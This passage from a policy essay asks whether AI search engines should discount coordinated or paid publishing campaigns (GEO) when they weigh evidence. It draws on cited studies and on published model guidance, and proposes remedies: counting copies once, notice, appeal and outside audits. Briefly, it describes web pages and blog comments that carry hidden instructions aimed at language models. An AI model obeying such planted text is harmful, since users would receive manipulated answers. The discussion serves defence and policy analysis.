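The third policy therefore adds little beyond penalizing honest coordination, and companies should not adopt it. Coordination is still a useful reason to investigate. Tang and colleagues found that the network changed its article style after the television exposé, so they recommend looking for lasting patterns in how accounts publish. But their rule for finding network accounts also matched 51 genuine news outlets that carried sponsored content, which they had to exclude. A company that automatically discounted every account the rule matched would have discounted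 those outlets' ordinary reporting too.

### The case for discounting, premise by premise

The general argument for discounting has three premises:

1. People who ask an engine a question want the balance of the evidence.
2. Campaigns distort that balance.
3. The company can correct the distortion at an acceptable cost.

The first premise fits most questions about what is true or what to buy. It also resembles a standard that OpenAI sets for its models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, says they should present significant views fairly and give each one attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. A campaign's paid articles can make a view look widely accepted without adding any evidence, so a model that judged acceptance by counting pages could follow the instruction and still be misled.

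Discounting a campaign's pages would make some answers worse. A user who asks what opponents of a new drug are arguing, for example, needs an answer that draws on those pages.

The second premise is true of some campaigns. Tang and colleagues found that 264 of the network's accounts had published 2,628 articles advertising GEO services. When they asked AI assistants which GEO agencies were good, 21 of 25 answers named at least one agency the network promoted, and one agency appeared in 17. These agencies may simply be well known, so the test does not prove that the articles caused the recommendations.

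Other results from the same study suggest that the distortion is uneven. A separate test of 40 clients at four levels of publishing confirmed that engines did not name clients with more articles more often. Tang and colleagues conclude that placement works less consistently than its sellers advertise. If many paid articles have little effect, discounting them will also have little effect, and the errors it causes will be harder to justify.

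The premise also assumes that the evidence was balanced before the campaign began. Suppose manufacturers wrote eight of the ten pages about whether wrist monitors are reliable. A patients' charity then persuades ten doctors to publish their own measurements. This campaign changes which pages the engine finds, but brings them closer to the real balance of the evidence. If the engine discounted the doctors' pages because the charity had organized them, it would restore the manufacturers' advantage.

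Whether the third premise holds depends on the policy. Detectors produce many false positives when campaigns are rare. If the engine only counts copies, a mistake reduces one publisher's influence on one claim. If it looks for hidden sponsors, a mistake means treating an honest publisher as dishonest. If it discounts all coordinated campaigns, even a correct detection can do harm. The four laboratories, for example, would be discounted because they really did coordinate.

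In their model of publishers and engines, Xu and colleagues identify another drawback of penalizing rewritten pages. A publisher that wants the most total citations, not just the largest gain from rewriting, may rewrite its best pages because they start with more citations. The penalty can therefore fall on the pages that were most useful to readers.

They also show why a defense may weaken over time. When the engine updates its defense, the visibility that rewritten pages lose is approximately

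c(1 − e)sα

Here e is the engine's error in estimating what the publisher is doing, on a scale from 0 to 1, s is the size of the manipulation, α is the strength of the defense, and c is a constant. Suppose the publisher halves the size of its edits and disguises them better, so that e rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The effect of the defense falls to 0.5 × 0.6/0.9, or one third, of what it was. Part of that decline comes from the smaller edits, which may also mislead less. The rest occurs because the engine is worse at recognizing the method.

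Together, these tests support counting copies once and, when the evidence is good, discounting hidden sponsors, but they do not support discounting people for working together.

### The case against, and the replies

Honest movements and public bodies also run campaigns. A health ministry may ask every clinic in the country to publish the same advice about blood pressure in the same week, so that patients hear a consistent message. An engine that discounted campaigns would give this advice less weight because the ministry had coordinated its publication well. This objection is decisive against the third policy but weak against the other two, because the clinics' pages all repeat the ministry's advice and so count as one source, and the ministry has not hidden its role.

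Mistaken discounts are likely to hurt small publishers most. Tang and colleagues suggest that engines consider an account's history as well as the reputation of the site that hosts it. The network's accounts on Bilibili had few followers, while the 11 genuine news outlets the study found there had a median of 913 followers. But a patient who opens an account to report a faulty monitor also has few followers and no history. The patient may never find out about a discount, while a large company can employ someone to notice when its citations fall. Lacking an audience should therefore not be enough to justify a discount. Signs such as promoting several unrelated clients under copied titles are better evidence, though a news outlet that sells advertising space can show them too.

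Discounting coordinated campaigns would also give a few companies power over which causes people hear about. OpenAI tells its models not to avoid or censor topics in ways that, if repeated at scale, might shut out some viewpoints from public life. A discount in a popular engine would have that scale. Counting copies once is less dangerous because the rule is the same for every cause, whereas deciding which movements are "campaigns" would give a company much more room to favor its own side.

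Companies also have commercial interests. Baidu owns both the assistant Wenxin and the publishing platform Baijiahao, which supplied 41% of Wenxin's citations in one of Tang and colleagues' tests. In another test, 13 of the 62 Baijiahao accounts that had promoted the clients were cited by at least one assistant, compared with 4 of 391 on Bilibili. This does not prove favoritism, since a company may find its own pages easier to index, but Baidu would have to discount material on its own platform to correct the problem.

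OpenAI forbids its models to pursue revenue for OpenAI or any other provider of language models. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company repeats that it intends to optimize responses for users' benefit and not for revenue. These commitments are useful, but they concern the model's behavior and responses. A company could favor an advertiser earlier, when its software chooses which pages the model will read, even if the model had no such aim.

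Governments could also press a company to treat their opponents as a coordinated campaign. When local law requires an OpenAI model to leave information out of an answer, OpenAI requires the model to tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. A similar notice about sources discounted under political pressure would not stop the pressure, but it would make the pressure harder to hide.

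Another objection is that publishers cannot challenge a secret rule, because when their citations fall they cannot tell whether the engine penalized them or found better pages. Publishing the rule, however, may show manipulators how to evade it, and they can adapt quickly. In the first days of September 2026, 71 of the 80 new articles naming the bicycle maker no longer used the ranking format. Many were supposed corrections that called rankings or AI answers misleading and then presented the company's "real" standing. Tang and colleagues note that the change coincided with a regulator's bulletin on GEO marketing, but they cannot link the two.

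Counting pages with a common origin as one source is a more durable rule than banning ranking articles. A published ban would have stopped working within days, but a new title doesn't change where an article came from. To evade the common-origin rule, a publisher would have to produce separate evidence, which helps readers, or hide the origin more carefully, which takes more effort than rewording. Companies can therefore publish the rule and keep some details of their detection methods secret.

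Defenders of discounting answer several of these objections by arguing that ranking is never neutral. An engine that finds a hundred pages and reads ten has given the other ninety no weight. If it treats every page as a separate source, it favors whoever publishes most. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a company can avoid responsibility by doing nothing, but it does not justify every intervention, because some forms of ranking are easier to abuse than others. Outsiders can test whether an engine counts copies the same way for both sides of a dispute. It would be much harder for them to test a company's private judgment that one side is a campaign and the other a movement.

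### What AI companies tell their models

The companies' published guidance is clearer about how models should treat instructions than about how they should weigh evidence. OpenAI tells its models that text from web pages has no authority by default, so they should treat any instructions in it as information. In one example, a web page contains an instruction for language models to add a certain link to their answers, and the correct response leaves out the link. In another, a model sorting comments on a blog about a dog business should classify a comment promoting a cryptocurrency as spam, even though the comment includes a note to language models that it is not spam.

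These rules cover the shop's hidden command to recommend its monitor, but not how much weight the model should give the shop's ordinary praise of it. Under OpenAI's separate rule on objectivity, models should use reliable sources, but none of these rules covers how to count ten pages with a common origin, or whether an undisclosed payment makes a source less reliable. Microsoft's warning about "AI Recommendation Poisoning" also concerned commands, which were hidden in links.

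According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a later update to its guidance, on August 18, 2026, clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This could matter when a campaign influences the question a user asks, such as why Monitor B won a comparison that never took place. The guidance describes how models are meant to behave, and OpenAI acknowledged in the earlier edition that its models did not yet fully follow it.

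OpenAI's usage policies prohibit using its models for political campaigning, including producing political messages at scale. The models may write a persuasive speech for a general audience, but not one designed to manipulate the political views of a particular person or demographic group. These rules may reduce the number of covert campaigns, but they cannot affect text that people write themselves or produce with another company's model.

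In *Claude's Constitution*, the guidance Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Askell and Carlsmith explain that the company generally prefers good judgment to strict rules because rules cannot anticipate every situation. But they think rules make the most sense when errors would have severe consequences, when individual judgment may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation.

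By these criteria, counting copies once should be a rule. Experiments have shown that repetition can sway language models, and publishers have a reason to make more copies if engines count each one. How far to trust an open advocate on a particular claim is better left to judgment. For example, a patients' charity may be a good source on what living with high blood pressure is like but a poor one on which drug works best.

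Guidance to a model can't solve the whole problem, because the model can't correct for pages that the company's search software never gave it.

### Who should act

Four parties could do something about a coordinated campaign, and each sees a different part of it.

| Who | What they can see | What they can do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The few pages it receives | Describe who is behind each claim | Cannot see common ownership or the pages left out |
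| The engine's company | Pages and publishing patterns across many sites | Group pages by origin before the model reads them | Has interests of its own |
| The publishing platform | Accounts, their history and their posting times | Investigate, label or remove accounts | Sees mainly its own site |
| The user | The answer and whatever the engine shows about its sources | Compare the sources and ask for others | May not look |

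The publishing platform can see the most about the accounts. Tang and colleagues advise platforms to screen accounts rather than individual articles. They recommend looking for the signs of coordination they had used to find the network, and for accounts with no audience whose names resemble news outlets. On Bilibili, they found 250 older accounts that first posted in 2024 or later, and 69 that resumed posting after at least a year. Across all three platforms, 116 accounts published 27.5% of the promotional articles, so acting on a small number of accounts could remove a large share of the material.

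If one platform acted alone, much of a campaign would stay online. Of the network's lesser-known clients, 82% appeared on at least two of the three platforms. Headlines from Bilibili reappeared on Baijiahao 1,394 times, about half of them within an hour. Most of the assistants in the study found the network's content mainly through copies on other websites, which no single platform could take down.

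The company that runs the engine can compare pages across those sites, so it should group them by origin. Asking the model to do this is less reliable, because grouping records beforehand worked far better in the GraphEcho experiments.

How the model writes the answer still matters. The model can write "the manufacturer's own test found" instead of the careless "reviews agree". It can also count a charity's letter as one argument or as 500 signatures, depending on the user's question.

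Users could judge for themselves if the engine showed them where its evidence came from. Wen and colleagues propose a "Why this answer" panel and an "Alternative evidence" button that would offer a separately retrieved set of sources. They suggest testing whether users can trace claims to specific passages, whether the evidence comes from several domains, and whether several independent alternatives are available.

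The number of domains is a poor measure of independence, because one manufacturer can own forty of them. It would be more useful to tell the user, for example, that six of the eight cited pages rely on one test the manufacturer paid for. The AI company would not have to decide whether the manufacturer's cause was good, and users who trusted the test could still rely on it. But many users never check their sources, so this information should supplement the AI company's grouping of sources.

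Regulators can pursue the businesses that organize hidden campaigns. Tang and colleagues recommend targeting agencies and their pools of accounts, because one client's articles can come from nearly two hundred accounts. Removing articles one at a time would leave the agency free to publish more.

### Notice, appeal and outside audit

A publisher can challenge a discount only if it knows about it. Wen and colleagues want regulators to require general disclosures about which sources an engine may use, how it filters candidates and how it selects citations. They think companies can provide these without revealing sensitive details. But these disclosures would not tell a particular publisher that the engine had discounted its site.

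Notifying those affected every time an engine grouped a few copies for one answer would be impractical. Notice is more reasonable when a company applies a lasting discount to an account or a website. It should identify the rule, the pages involved and the main evidence. This would also alert real manipulators, but GEO agencies already query engines repeatedly to see which pages they cite, so they would probably detect the discount anyway.

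A publisher's grounds for appeal depend on the company's policy. If the engine mislabels a laboratory's test as a copy, the laboratory can supply its original measurements. A nurse wrongly flagged as paid can't prove that nobody paid her, so the company should have to produce evidence that she was, such as a contract or the same review on accounts that promote unrelated clients. If the company discounted campaigns simply for being coordinated, an advocacy group that had openly organized a hundred articles would have no factual error to point out. It could only argue that its cause deserved an exception, and the company would then have to judge the cause.

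The appeal process also has to be cheap enough for a patient or a small clinic to use. Google's recent changes in Europe are a possible model. They let publishers get detailed reasons for decisions and take disputes to an outside body.

Appeals reveal only the mistakes that publishers notice, so outside audits are necessary too. Wen and colleagues describe one that needs no special access and would cost an estimated $50 to $300 or so. An auditor would put questions on a range of topics to several engines every day for two weeks, then weekly. They would record the answers and citations, including how often each domain appeared and how long its citations lasted. Such an audit could reveal that an engine cited its owner's platform unusually often.

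Without the company's help, auditors could not see which pages the engine had found and left out, so they could not tell whether a page had been discounted or was a poor match for the question. Wen and colleagues suggest giving auditors summary reports on which sources are eligible and controlled access to run test queries. They cite as precedents the regulatory sandboxes required by the EU's AI Act, where companies test AI systems under supervision, and a similar British program for medical AI.

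With that access, an auditor could test for political bias directly. The auditor would prepare two accurate, signed campaigns on opposite sides of a dispute, with the same number of pages and equally good evidence, and submit both to the engine in a closed test. If far more pages from one side reached the model, and the result held up in tests on other disputes, the company would have to explain the difference.
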